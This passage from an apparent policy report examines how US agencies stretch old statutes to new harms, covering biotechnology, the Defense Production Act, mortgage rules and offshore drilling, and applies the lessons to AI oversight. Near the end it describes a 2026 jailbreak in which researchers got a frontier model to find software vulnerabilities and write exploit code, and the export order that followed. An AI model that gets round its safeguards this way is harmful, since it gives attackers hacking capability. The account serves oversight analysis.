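An agency that wants to act on a harm its statute fits poorly can make a scope claim, which extends its authority by describing the new harm as one it already regulates. Agencies have about forty years of experience doing this with genetic engineering. In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate. It divided the work among the FDA, the EPA and the Department of Agriculture, much as the Super Intelligence Force may now divide AI.

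The company AquaBounty gave Atlantic salmon a growth hormone gene from another salmon species, along with a stretch of DNA from an eel-like fish that keeps the gene switched on. The salmon reached market size in roughly half the usual time. No statute specifically covered engineered animals, so the FDA had to decide how to handle them. In 2009 it explained in formal guidance that the inserted DNA was an article intended to affect the structure or function of an animal's body, and therefore an animal drug. The FDA had relied on nearly the same wording in its failed attempt to regulate cigarettes.

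The FDA approved AquaBounty's salmon in November 2015, about twenty years after the company first approached the agency. Congress then kept the fish off the market until officials had dealt with labelling, and the FDA did not lift its import ban until 2019. Environmental and fishing groups sued, and in December 2019 a federal judge in California ruled that the animal drug law did give the FDA authority over the fish. In November 2020 the same judge ruled that the agency had failed to properly assess the consequences of the salmon escaping and establishing themselves in the wild, but he left the approval in place while the FDA did more work. AquaBounty sold its first American harvest in 2021 and, short of money, stopped farming fish in December 2024.

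An animal drug review mainly covers whether the drug is safe for the animal, whether people can safely eat the animal, and whether the drug works, which for the salmon meant that the fish grew faster. Many objectors were more worried about wild salmon, and they won on that point under environmental laws that apply to federal agencies generally.

The Department of Agriculture regulated engineered plants under a law against plant pests, such as the insects, fungi and bacteria that damage crops. Rules from 1987 covered a plant if its developer had used material from a pest. At first, this included most engineered crops, because scientists usually inserted genes using *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that causes tumours in plants. But coverage depended on a laboratory technique, which was a poor guide to the risk of the finished plant.

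Developers found other techniques. The lawn care company Scotts used tiny metal particles, and no pest material, to shoot genes into Kentucky bluegrass. The grass could survive the weedkiller glyphosate, so a farmer who found it in the wrong field might have trouble getting rid of it. In 2011 the department confirmed that the grass fell outside its rules. In 2016 it gave the same answer about a mushroom that a Pennsylvania State University scientist had edited to brown more slowly.

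Even when officials could review a plant as a possible plant pest, the law limited what they could do about it. Organic farmers feared that pollen from a glyphosate-resistant alfalfa would contaminate their own crop, and environmental groups expected farmers to spray more weedkiller. The Department of Agriculture concluded that the alfalfa was not a plant pest and released it from regulation. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2013 in *Center for Food Safety v. Vilsack*. The court reasoned that these harms, even if real, were not the kind that plant pests cause, and that the department had no power to keep regulating the alfalfa after finding that it was not a plant pest.

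In 2020 the department tried to repair the scheme with a revised rule that put more emphasis on a plant's new trait and less on how the developer had made it. The rule also exempted plants with changes that conventional breeding could produce. On 2 December 2024 a federal judge in California threw the rule out because the department had not adequately justified the exemptions. That brought back the pre-2020 rules, including the old test about pest material. The department lost because of its reasoning, not because it lacked authority, so an agency whose statute reaches a harm can still lose a rule that it fails to justify.

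### Should agencies make scope claims?

The best-known defence is *Old Statutes, New Problems* (2014), by the law professors Jody Freeman and David Spence. They studied how the EPA dealt with climate change and how the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission dealt with changing electricity markets, both under decades-old laws. Congress had become too divided to update those laws, so if the agencies had not adapted them, there would often have been no policy at all. Freeman and Spence found that the agencies moved carefully because presidents, congressional committees and courts could punish them for going too far. They concluded that judges should not be especially suspicious of an agency just because its statute is old.

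Lazarus (2024) argues that Congress deliberately chose broad language in environmental law because it knew it could not anticipate every scientific and technical change. Judges who demand a second, more specific statute therefore override the choice Congress made in the first one.

Jack Corrigan and Owen Daniels make a similar case for AI in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*. They argue that agencies can start immediately, and that it is easier to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about every industry. Their example is the Federal Aviation Administration, which must set minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines and "appliances", whether or not these contain AI. They accept that some uses of AI will fall outside every agency's authority and need new statutes.

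The objection to scope claims is that they change the questions officials ask. Once the FDA calls a salmon's DNA a drug, its staff must review it as a drug. Once the Department of Agriculture calls a crop a possible pest, its analysis leaves out contamination of a neighbour's organic field. This problem is easy to miss because the agency is reviewing something, and the public may assume that the review covers what people are worried about.

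An agency's claim that an existing statute covers a new harm might also reduce the pressure on Congress to legislate. Four decades after the framework, Congress has not passed a general statute on engineered organisms, but it did pass a tobacco law after the FDA lost in court. Two cases cannot settle this, particularly since the tobacco law took nine years and needed a friendlier Congress and president.

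The aviation example works because officials ask if the aircraft is safe to fly, whether or not its autopilot uses AI. This suggests that a scope claim is worth making when the question officials already ask is close to the right one, or when a partial answer would still be valuable. It is much less attractive when officials have to pretend that the harm is something else.

### A short test for any hook

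The cases suggest six questions:

1. Is the power in force, and has its trigger occurred?
2. What must officials find before they can use the power, and does that finding concern the harm?
3. If officials applied the rest of the statute as well, would the result make sense?
4. Has the agency used the power this way before, or has it denied having it?
5. How much of the economy would the agency control, and has Congress refused to grant that control?
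6. Does the agency know the subject?

A bad answer to any of the first three questions can defeat even a modest rule. The others mostly affect how sceptical a court will be.

Biden's since-revoked order, for example, required frontier AI developers to report under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law meant to keep industry able to supply the national defence. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported the start of the scheme in January 2024. That September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports on the largest training runs, but it never finished the rule. A new scheme would need a new instruction from the president.

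The weakest point is whether section 705 of the Defense Production Act is still in force. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* gives 30 September 2026 as the expiry date for most of the Act's powers and describes a bill to extend them by five years. Taxpayers for Common Sense records a lapse as recently as October and November 2025, so timely renewal is not a safe assumption. Section 705 provides that its power continues for two years after the Act lapses, but the section is not among the permanent provisions listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), so a company could argue that the power had expired. If the section is in force, its trigger is easy to satisfy. No sale, fraud or defect has to occur, so officials could ask about a model that a developer is still training or uses only internally, which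 few of the hooks in step one allow.

Officials may request only information they need to enforce or administer the Act. They could reasonably say that they need to know whether AI developers can supply reliable models to the armed forces and protect those models from theft. Tests of a model's hacking skills fit that purpose well, but an official would have a weak legal basis for requesting reports on how a chatbot treats lonely teenagers. The president may ask for whatever he considers necessary or appropriate, and *Loper Bright* requires judges to respect that kind of open discretion within its limits.

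The rest of the statute does not force officials to do anything absurd once they receive a report. They don't have to ban a model that a report describes as dangerous, so the problem that defeated the FDA does not arise.

The historical record is mixed. LawAI explains that the Commerce Department has long used section 705 to survey defence-related industries, and it surveyed the AI sector in 1994. But those were one-time surveys, whereas Biden's order required reports indefinitely. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush objected that using the power to collect industrial data in peacetime would intrude on business owners. A judge might mention that remark but would not have to follow it.

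Requiring a handful of companies to file reports is a small claim of regulatory power compared with setting national energy policy. Congress has passed no frontier AI statute, and a company would probably argue that this amounts to a refusal to regulate. That argument is weaker here than in *West Virginia*, where the EPA had effectively adopted a specific scheme that Congress had rejected several times.

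The Commerce Department now manages the voluntary reviews of frontier models, so it could make a better case for its expertise in AI than the EPA could for its expertise in the electricity grid.

If the Act is in force, compulsory reporting would probably survive a lawsuit, provided the questions stayed close to national defence. LawAI considered the main objections to the 2023 scheme legally dubious, including the claim that the Act concerns production and not restriction. In theory, the president could also use the Act to license developers, by allocating materials and facilities so that only approved developers received advanced chips. No president has used that allocation power since the end of the Cold War. A court would probably see such a scheme as control over a major industry through an old and vague provision, and require clear authorisation, which the Act does not contain.

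Judges can rule on a power only if somebody challenges it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes the current model reviews as a de facto licensing system. As long as developers cooperate, they have little reason to sue, so no court will decide whether a statute supports the reviews. If a company ignored the Super Intelligence Force's instruction to report incidents, section 705 would be one of the few provisions officials might use to compel it to report.

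## Step three: check whether the agency will give the harm priority

An agency can have clear authority over a harm for years and do very little about it. Congress usually permits an agency to act and lets its head decide how much staff and money to commit. Courts seldom interfere with that decision. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to bring a case.

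The third check is about the agency's incentives. Most regulators have a primary mission, on which Congress and the public mainly judge them, and at least one secondary mission added by statute or political pressure. For an agency older than the AI industry, addressing AI harms will usually be a secondary mission.

### Why measurable work crowds out other work

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1991. An employer wants an employee to do two jobs but can observe only an imperfect measure of the effort on each, *x*₁ = *t*₁ + *e*₁ and *x*₂ = *t*₂ + *e*₂, where *t* is effort and *e* is random error. The employee earns a salary plus a bonus of *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂. When the error can be large, the bonus is risky, and employees want extra pay for taking risks. The employer therefore does best to attach only a small bonus to a job that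 is hard to measure.

Now suppose both jobs draw on the same working hours. An hour takes the same effort on either job, so the employee spends every hour on the one with the higher bonus rate. If nobody can measure the second job, *a*₂ is zero, and even a small bonus for the first job leads the employee to abandon the second. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares about both jobs may do better to pay a flat salary, as long as people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. Their best-known example is teachers, who may neglect students' curiosity and clear thinking if schools pay them for test scores.

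Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied this model to federal agencies, with Congress as the employer and budgets, hearings and new powers in place of the bonus. He predicted that agencies will neglect a goal that is both hard to measure and in conflict with a more measurable one. This can happen even if officials want exactly what Congress wants and no industry has captured them, because Congress cannot be sure of their motives and must judge them by visible results. Biber accepted that Congress's rewards are much cruder than a company's bonuses and that using them takes up legislators' time.

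Biber's main example is the Forest Service, which manages the national forests. Laws of 1960 and 1976 required it to look after wildlife, recreation and soil as well as produce timber. Logs are easy to count, but scenery and the health of a rare species are much harder to measure. Logging reached record levels in the 1980s, and in a 1990 survey the agency's own employees said it was heavily focused on timber. When biologists warned in the 1970s that logging threatened the spotted owl, the agency was slow to collect information about the bird. Biber notes that President Ronald Reagan and the congressional committees that set the budget were also pressing for more timber, so Congress's spending rewarded timber even though its laws called for balance.

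Better measures could help an agency avoid this problem, but they can be expensive. A researcher in the 1980s estimated that tracking the yearly population of one bird species in one forest could cost more than $1 million a year. Success at preventing rare disasters is especially hard to measure, because a year without one can mean that the agency did its job well or was lucky. Agencies also pay less than private employers, so they often rely on a clear mission to attract staff, who may not want a different one.

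The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered another explanation in *Bureaucracy* (1989). He thought agency heads often care more about autonomy, meaning undisputed control over their agency's work, than about a bigger budget, so they avoid tasks that require unfamiliar skills, force them to share decisions with other agencies, or set their supporters against one another. In an example Biber repeats, the Federal Bureau of Investigation long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings, which were relatively easy to solve. It gave less attention to drugs and organised crime, which were harder to investigate and exposed agents to a greater risk of corruption.

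Wilson's account is more pessimistic than the multitask model. Under the model, agencies would do more work on AI if Congress rewarded it generously, but on Wilson's account an agency head who feared years of disputes with other agencies might still turn the work down. The FDA was one exception in 1996, when it took on the tobacco industry although doing so was bound to make it a powerful enemy.

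### A worked example

The following agency and its numbers are invented. A consumer agency has 100 investigators. Its primary mission is to recover money from scams, and Congress has recently added the investigation of dangerous AI models. The agency's head assigns *t*₁ people to scams and *t*₂ to AI so as to maximise the credit the agency receives:

*w*₁√*t*₁ + *w*₂√*t*₂, where *t*₁ + *t*₂ = 100

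The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ stand for how much visible credit each mission earns. The square roots reflect diminishing returns, since the first few investigators take the most promising cases. At the best split, moving one more person between the missions gains nothing, which requires *w*₁/√*t*₁ = *w*₂/√*t*₂, so *t*₂/*t*₁ = (*w*₂/*w*₁)².

If the weights are equal, each mission gets 50 people. If work on scams earns four times as much credit as work on AI, the staffing ratio of AI to scams is 1 to 16, and AI gets 100/17, or about 6 people. The staffing gap is much wider than the credit gap because the weights are squared.

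The missions may also conflict directly. For example, AI companies under investigation may become less willing to help the agency trace scammers. Suppose each person working on AI reduces the agency's credit on its primary mission by 0.1 units. With *w*₁ = 4 and *w*₂ = 1, the head now maximises 4√*t*₁ + √*t*₂ − 0.1*t*₂. The best split satisfies 2/√*t*₁ = 0.5/√*t*₂ − 0.1, which puts about 3 people on AI. The agency's total credit is about 41 units, so losing roughly a quarter of 1% of it for each person working on AI is enough to halve the AI team.

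| Credit for scams compared with AI | Credit lost per person on AI | People on AI, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | None | 50 |
| Twice as much | None | 20 |
| Four times as much | None | 6 |
| Four times as much | 0.1 | 3 |
| Four times as much | 0.2 | 1 or 2 |

If Congress doubled the agency's staff to 200 and there were no conflict, the AI team would grow from 6 to 12, which is still 6% of the total. A bigger general budget does not change the agency's priorities. A disaster might change them, because it can suddenly raise the credit for the neglected mission, but by then the harm has happened.

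### The Federal Reserve and abusive mortgages

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, sets interest rates and supervises many banks. Congress gave it another job in 1994 through the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act, after complaints that lenders were pushing people, many of them elderly, into expensive loans secured on their homes. Federal Reserve History's *Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994* (2024) explains that the Act's own restrictions covered only very expensive refinancing and home improvement loans, such as those with an annual rate more than 10 percentage points above a comparable government bond. But Congress also told the Fed to write rules against other mortgage lending it found unfair, deceptive or abusive. Those rules could apply to any mortgage lender, bank or not.

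Subprime lending, or lending to people with weak credit records, grew from $35 billion in 1994 to $665 billion in 2005, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Practices that had worried Congress in 1994, such as lending without checking whether the borrower could repay, became much more common.

The Fed's first significant response was a December 2001 rule that lowered the rate threshold from 10 points to 8, the lowest the Act allowed, and made lenders count the cost of a much-criticised type of credit insurance. Lenders largely stopped selling that insurance, so this part worked. *Gramlich explains Fed HOEPA move*, in National Mortgage News, reported that the Fed expected the changes to raise the Act's coverage from 9% to 26% of subprime loans. But most subprime loans stayed below the new threshold. Even at the peak in 2005, the Act covered only about 36,000 loans, less than 0.5%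 of that year's refinancing and home improvement loans.

The Fed issued broad rules in July 2008, fourteen years after it received the power. The rules created a category of "higher-priced mortgages" meant to include the whole subprime market, and required lenders to verify that borrowers could repay these loans. By then defaults had risen sharply and the subprime market had shrunk. Congress moved the power to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010.

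HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable* reported that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crash, called the Fed's failure to set prudent lending standards "pivotal". Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Fed until 2006, gave several reasons for the Fed's caution. Many of the largest subprime lenders were not banks, and nobody examined them regularly, so he doubted that new rules would be enforced well. Fed officials also feared cutting off credit to people who had always struggled to get it, and expected predatory lenders to find ways around any list of banned practices. Ben Bernanke, his successor, shared many of these doubts at the time but later wrote that the Act was "probably the best method then available".

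The case fits the multitask model only in part. The model predicts that an agency will do reasonably well on goals that help each other. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Role of the Federal Reserve in Banking Supervision and Regulation* (2010) describes protecting consumers and keeping banks sound as closely aligned missions, since a loan the customer can't afford is bad for both. But many lenders were selling their mortgages to investors, and for several years few loans went bad, so harm to borrowers did not look like a danger to banks.

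The more serious conflict was probably with the Fed's job of managing the economy. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Expansion* recounts that after the 2001 recession Greenspan praised mortgage markets to Congress as "a powerful stabilizing force", because people were borrowing against their homes and spending the money. Strict lending rules might have weakened a recovery that the Fed was trying to support with low interest rates. This is an inference, because no document quoted in these accounts shows officials explicitly making that trade-off.

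A shortage of staff is a less convincing explanation. In 2005 the Fed's regional banks had about 2,500 people in their supervision departments, and the Inquiry Commission criticised the Fed's leaders for rejecting proposals from their own staff. The leaders made the decision, and their beliefs about regulation may have mattered as much as their incentives. *Financial Regulatory Agency Behavior* also casts doubt on the idea that the combination of missions was to blame. It used the annual reports of the Fed and two other bank regulators from the 1960s to 2006, and found that the priority they gave to consumer protection rose and fell with politics, financial crises and each agency's own history. An agency's treatment of one mission can evidently improve or worsen over the decades while its combination of missions stays the same.

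### The Minerals Management Service and offshore drilling

Oil companies pay the US government royalties on what they extract from federal land and waters. Until 1982 the US Geological Survey, an agency of scientists, collected the money and did it badly. A government commission found that underpayment and theft of oil were costing several hundred million dollars a year. In January 1982 James Watt, the Secretary of the Interior, created the Minerals Management Service to take over. He soon also put it in charge of leasing offshore areas to oil companies and regulating the safety of their drilling.

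On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped into the sea. Many critics blamed the agency's design. Royalties depend on production, and strict safety rules can slow production, so they argued that an agency that both collected royalties and enforced safety rules would go easy on safety. Some of its staff also appeared to be too close to the industry. Government investigators had found that employees in a Louisiana office overseeing drilling had accepted meals, tickets to sports events, and hunting and fishing trips from the companies. In May 2010 Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the agency's "three distinct and conflicting missions" among separate bodies. The revenue office opened that October, and separate bureaus for leasing and safety followed a year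 later.

*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a doctoral dissertation that later became a book, disputed this explanation. Carrigan pointed out that the agency had kept its revenue and safety staff far apart. In 2008, 56% of its accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and almost none in Louisiana, where 69% of its engineers and investigators were. The separation was so great that safety staff failed to pass on production figures that the revenue staff needed. It therefore seems unlikely that inspectors were helping the revenue staff to maximise royalties.

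Critics had also objected that Congress let the offshore division keep some of the money it raised from oil companies. That money came from rents on leases not yet producing oil, and Congress capped the amount in advance, so approving more drilling would not have increased the division's budget. It could have reduced the rents by turning idle leases into producing ones.

The conflict between leasing and safety was more serious, because the same division did both. Carrigan accepted that this allowed officials to favour development over safety, but he attributed their preference mainly to presidents, Congress and a public that wanted more domestic oil. Two agencies had shared the offshore work before 1982, and their poor coordination had caused delays, duplication and neglect. He thought the reformers of 2010 risked bringing those problems back.

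He argues persuasively that inspectors did not sacrifice safety to collect more revenue. But some of his own figures suggest that revenue crowded out safety through Congress. Royalties produce a dollar figure that auditors can check, and from 1986 to 2009 Congress's auditors wrote 34 reports mainly about the agency's revenue work and seven mainly about its offshore work. Congress responded to the revenue division's failures by giving it more money. The revenue division's staff rose from 466 in 1983 to 691 in 1997, while the offshore division's fell from almost 1,100 to 853. Revenue's share of the two divisions' combined staff grew from about 30% to 45%.

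In a regression on 27 years of budgets, Carrigan found that before 1997 each extra dollar for revenue was associated with about two dollars less for the offshore division. This does not show that one caused the other, because the data cover so few years and both budgets followed long trends. After Congress let the offshore division use the rents more widely, its budget rose by 34% between 1997 and 2009, which only returned it to its 1986 level after adjusting for inflation.

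Apart from budget hearings, the agency's officials testified at ten congressional hearings on offshore regulation between 1986 and 1989, the period that included the Exxon Valdez tanker spill, and at none between 1998 and 2009. An agency earns very little credit for improving safety if legislators stop asking about it for twelve years, and the AI team in the worked example is in a similar position.

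### Do agencies with several missions perform worse?

Carrigan also tested the general claim on 144 federal agencies. To measure their performance, he used grades that the White House budget office gave nearly all government programmes between 2002 and 2008, under President George W. Bush. He used only the score for whether a programme achieved its goals, from 0 to 100, and averaged it for each agency, giving larger programmes more weight.

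The 38 agencies that combined regulation with some other function scored 47.9 on average. The other 106, which either only regulated or did not regulate at all, scored 56.9. A gap that large would appear less than 2% of the time if the two groups were the same. The gap was about 9.5 points after adjusting for each agency's funding and political leaning, or for its funding and department.

In government surveys, 29% of employees at the combined agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere. When Carrigan took this into account, the combined agencies still performed significantly worse, so confusion about goals explained only part of the gap. He suggested that their work might require more coordination. If so, dividing them would not necessarily help, because the separate agencies would still have to coordinate.

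The scores have limitations. Agencies with a conservative reputation received noticeably higher grades from the Bush White House, although he adjusted for this. Only 11 of the agencies did nothing but regulate. The grades measured progress towards goals the agencies had helped to set, so an agency could neglect a mission and still score well on it by choosing easy targets.

The combined agencies did about equally badly at both kinds of work, scoring 49.0 on regulation and 48.2 on everything else, which is the strongest evidence against the simple account. If they regularly sacrificed regulation to their other missions, their regulatory scores should have been lower. But these are averages, and they would look the same if half the agencies neglected regulation and the other half neglected something else. The Geological Survey, for example, neglected revenue. The multitask model predicts that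 agencies will neglect their less visible mission, which may not be regulation.

A later study, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the people or companies their programmes dealt with. The Minerals Management Service was in that position when it sold leases to an oil company and then inspected the company's rigs.

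This evidence makes a combined mandate a warning sign, and a stronger one if the missions conflict and only one is easy to measure. It does not show that a combined mandate is enough to cause a disaster, or that a single-mission agency would have prevented the 2010 spill. A bureau responsible only for safety would still have answered to the same president and Congress, who wanted more oil.

### Signs of neglect in public records

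Outsiders rarely see an agency head choosing between missions, but they can often see the results in five kinds of public record.

| Record | Possible sign of neglect | Example | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget lines | The mission has no line of its own, or its line shrinks while others grow | The Minerals Management Service's regulatory budget fell 24% in real terms over the 15 years to 1997, while revenue's budget grew | The workload fell too |
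| Staff | Few people work on it full time, or posts stay empty | The offshore division lost 22% of its staff between 1983 and 1997 | Contractors or better software do the work |
| Rules issued | Years pass before the agency makes broad use of a power | The Fed received its mortgage power in 1994 and issued broad rules in 2008 | Existing rules are adequate |
| Enforcement actions | Cases remain rare while complaints continue | The Fed fined Citigroup $70 million in 2004, but consumer groups kept reporting abuses across the market | Most companies comply, or the complaints are weak |
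| Reports to the legislature | The agency's head hardly mentions the mission, and legislators do not ask | The Minerals Management Service's officials testified at no hearings on offshore regulation from 1998 to 2009 | Nothing happened that justified a hearing |

The number of rules is probably the easiest of these to misread. The Fed issued a rule in 2001, so a count would have shown activity, but the Act still covered very few loans. The share of the market a rule affects is a better measure. Similarly, a large fine may show that an agency takes a problem seriously, or only that one company's conduct was too bad to ignore.

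Budgets and staffing are useful signs of an agency's priorities because they change before a disaster, whereas enforcement figures may look fine until one happens. But budgets and staffing need to be compared with the workload. An AI team that stays at 20 people while developers release twice as many models is falling behind, even though its budget looks stable.

An agency that has never worked on AI will have no such record. Officials deciding whether to make it responsible for an AI harm can instead look at the last secondary mission Congress gave it. They can check how many people were working on that mission five years later and when the agency's head last mentioned it to Congress.

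## Step four: check whether the agency can detect and stop the harm

An agency may have a suitable statute and a head who takes a harm seriously, yet still fail to prevent it. Its staff may hear of the danger too late or misunderstand it, or they may have no order available that fits the problem. The fourth check consists of four questions:

1. Does the agency receive the information? For a frontier model, this includes test results, records of incidents, and what the developer does with the model internally. Some states now set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but most federal agencies depend on what companies choose to tell them.
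2. Can its staff interpret the information? A report that a model refused 99% of dangerous requests means little to someone who cannot judge how hard the requests were to refuse.
3. Can the agency act before the harm occurs?
4. Is its remedy proportionate? A company may ignore a small fine, while a total ban can hurt many people who were doing nothing dangerous.

Adding up the delays helps answer the third question. Suppose a developer plans to release a dangerous model in 45 days. It tells the agency after 20 days, the staff need 30 days to test the model, and the lawyers need 25 days to obtain an order. The agency is ready on day 75, a month too late. Doubling the number of testers might cut the testing time to 15 days, but the agency would still not be ready until day 60. The other delays depend on when the law makes the developer report and how quickly it lets the agency issue an order.

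### AIG and the savings-bank regulator

American International Group (AIG) was one of the world's largest insurers when it set up a small savings bank, or thrift, around 1999. Federal law made the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) the supervisor of companies that owned thrifts, so the OTS became responsible for overseeing all of AIG. The thrift had about $1 billion in assets, while the whole group had about $1 trillion.

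The danger came from a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which sold credit default swaps. In these contracts, it collected a fee from a bank and promised to compensate the bank if particular debts went bad. At the end of 2007, its main portfolio of swaps covered about $527 billion of debt. Nearly $80 billion of that was in securities built from mortgages and other loans, many of them subprime.

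Many of the contracts also required AIG to hand over cash or other collateral if the securities lost market value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG. AIG could therefore run out of cash long before most of the debts defaulted. Goldman Sachs made its first large demand for collateral in the summer of 2007. Rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September 2008, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion. The government's total commitment reached about $182 billion, although the government later recovered the money with a profit. Besides the swaps, heavy losses on mortgage securities that AIG had bought with cash from lending out its insurers' investments also contributed to the crisis.

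The OTS could examine the group and ask for its records. But John Reich, who ran the agency at the time, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that as late as September 2008 he had "no clue" how large AIG's liability on the swaps was.

His acting successor, Scott Polakoff, testified to the Senate in March 2009 that the OTS had concentrated on whether the underlying debts would be repaid and had given too little attention to what would happen if their market value fell. He said the agency should have taken a different approach to the swaps by 2004. Polakoff accepted that the OTS supervised the whole group, so a lack of legal authority does not explain much of the failure. The Inquiry Commission concluded that the agency lacked the capability to supervise a company of AIG's size and complexity and had not understood its responsibility for the whole company.

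The agency also missed the period when it could have acted easily. AIG Financial Products decided on its own to stop selling swaps on subprime securities around the end of 2005, but it left its existing swaps in place. When the OTS lowered its rating of AIG in early 2008 and demanded improvements, it could not cancel contracts that banks were relying on.

More expertise might not have been enough, since regulators with far larger staffs also underestimated the risk of mortgage securities. But thrift examiners naturally focus on whether trouble elsewhere in a group could hurt the thrift, and at AIG that focus drew their attention away from the main danger. Congress abolished the OTS in 2010 and gave supervision of thrift owners to the Federal Reserve.

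### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department acted against an AI company within days of hearing about a possible danger, but it had difficulty with the remedy.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

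This was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately require one company to get an export licence, immediately and without public rulemaking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers items that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never used the 2018 power before.

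The immediate concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials learned of the researchers' report and feared that foreign intelligence services could access the hacking skills the safeguards were supposed to block.

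The order applied inside the United States too, because showing a controlled item to a foreign national there counts as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that barring them could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem.

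The legal basis was doubtful even for foreign users. Fable's users send requests to a server and receive answers, but never get a copy of the model. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as outside export controls. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

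The government might respond that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the deemed export rule already excludes the finished version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the original code. Anthropic complied, but one of its customers, which has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

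David Sacks, defending the government, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. He described the jailbreak as serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

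Earlier in the year, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That dispute made it easier to suspect that the order was a punishment, but it does not show that the security concern was invented.

Anthropic published the more detailed evidence. Every model it tested, including its small and less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. This is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker might have got from Fable with the same technique. The evidence also comes from a company judging its own product.

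On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the order and the criteria for lifting it. They also asked whether he had checked other developers' models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on future releases. Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to recognise the reported technique. Anthropic found that the classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding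 requests more often. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and access began returning the next day.

Anthropic also promised the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Officials had thus used a rule about foreigners to obtain a safety repair and a testing arrangement. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that officials probably focused on foreign nationals because the only legal tool immediately available applied to them.

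Of the four questions, the government did best on speed, although it acted only after release. It did not need a reporting duty to learn of the jailbreak, because another company's research revealed it, but the next company to discover one may not disclose it. The remedy was badly matched to the danger because it stopped cybersecurity staff from using Mythos for defence and did not restrict other developers' models that, according to Anthropic, could do the same things. A better power would have let officials order Anthropic to block the technique by a set date, and suspend Fable only if the company failed to do so.

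It is harder to judge how well officials understood the information. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the officials who issued the order either had other evidence or gave the centre's view less weight than Kessler implied.

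### The Commerce Department's model reviews

The centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Its name changed again in 2026 to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that works mostly on measurement and technical standards.

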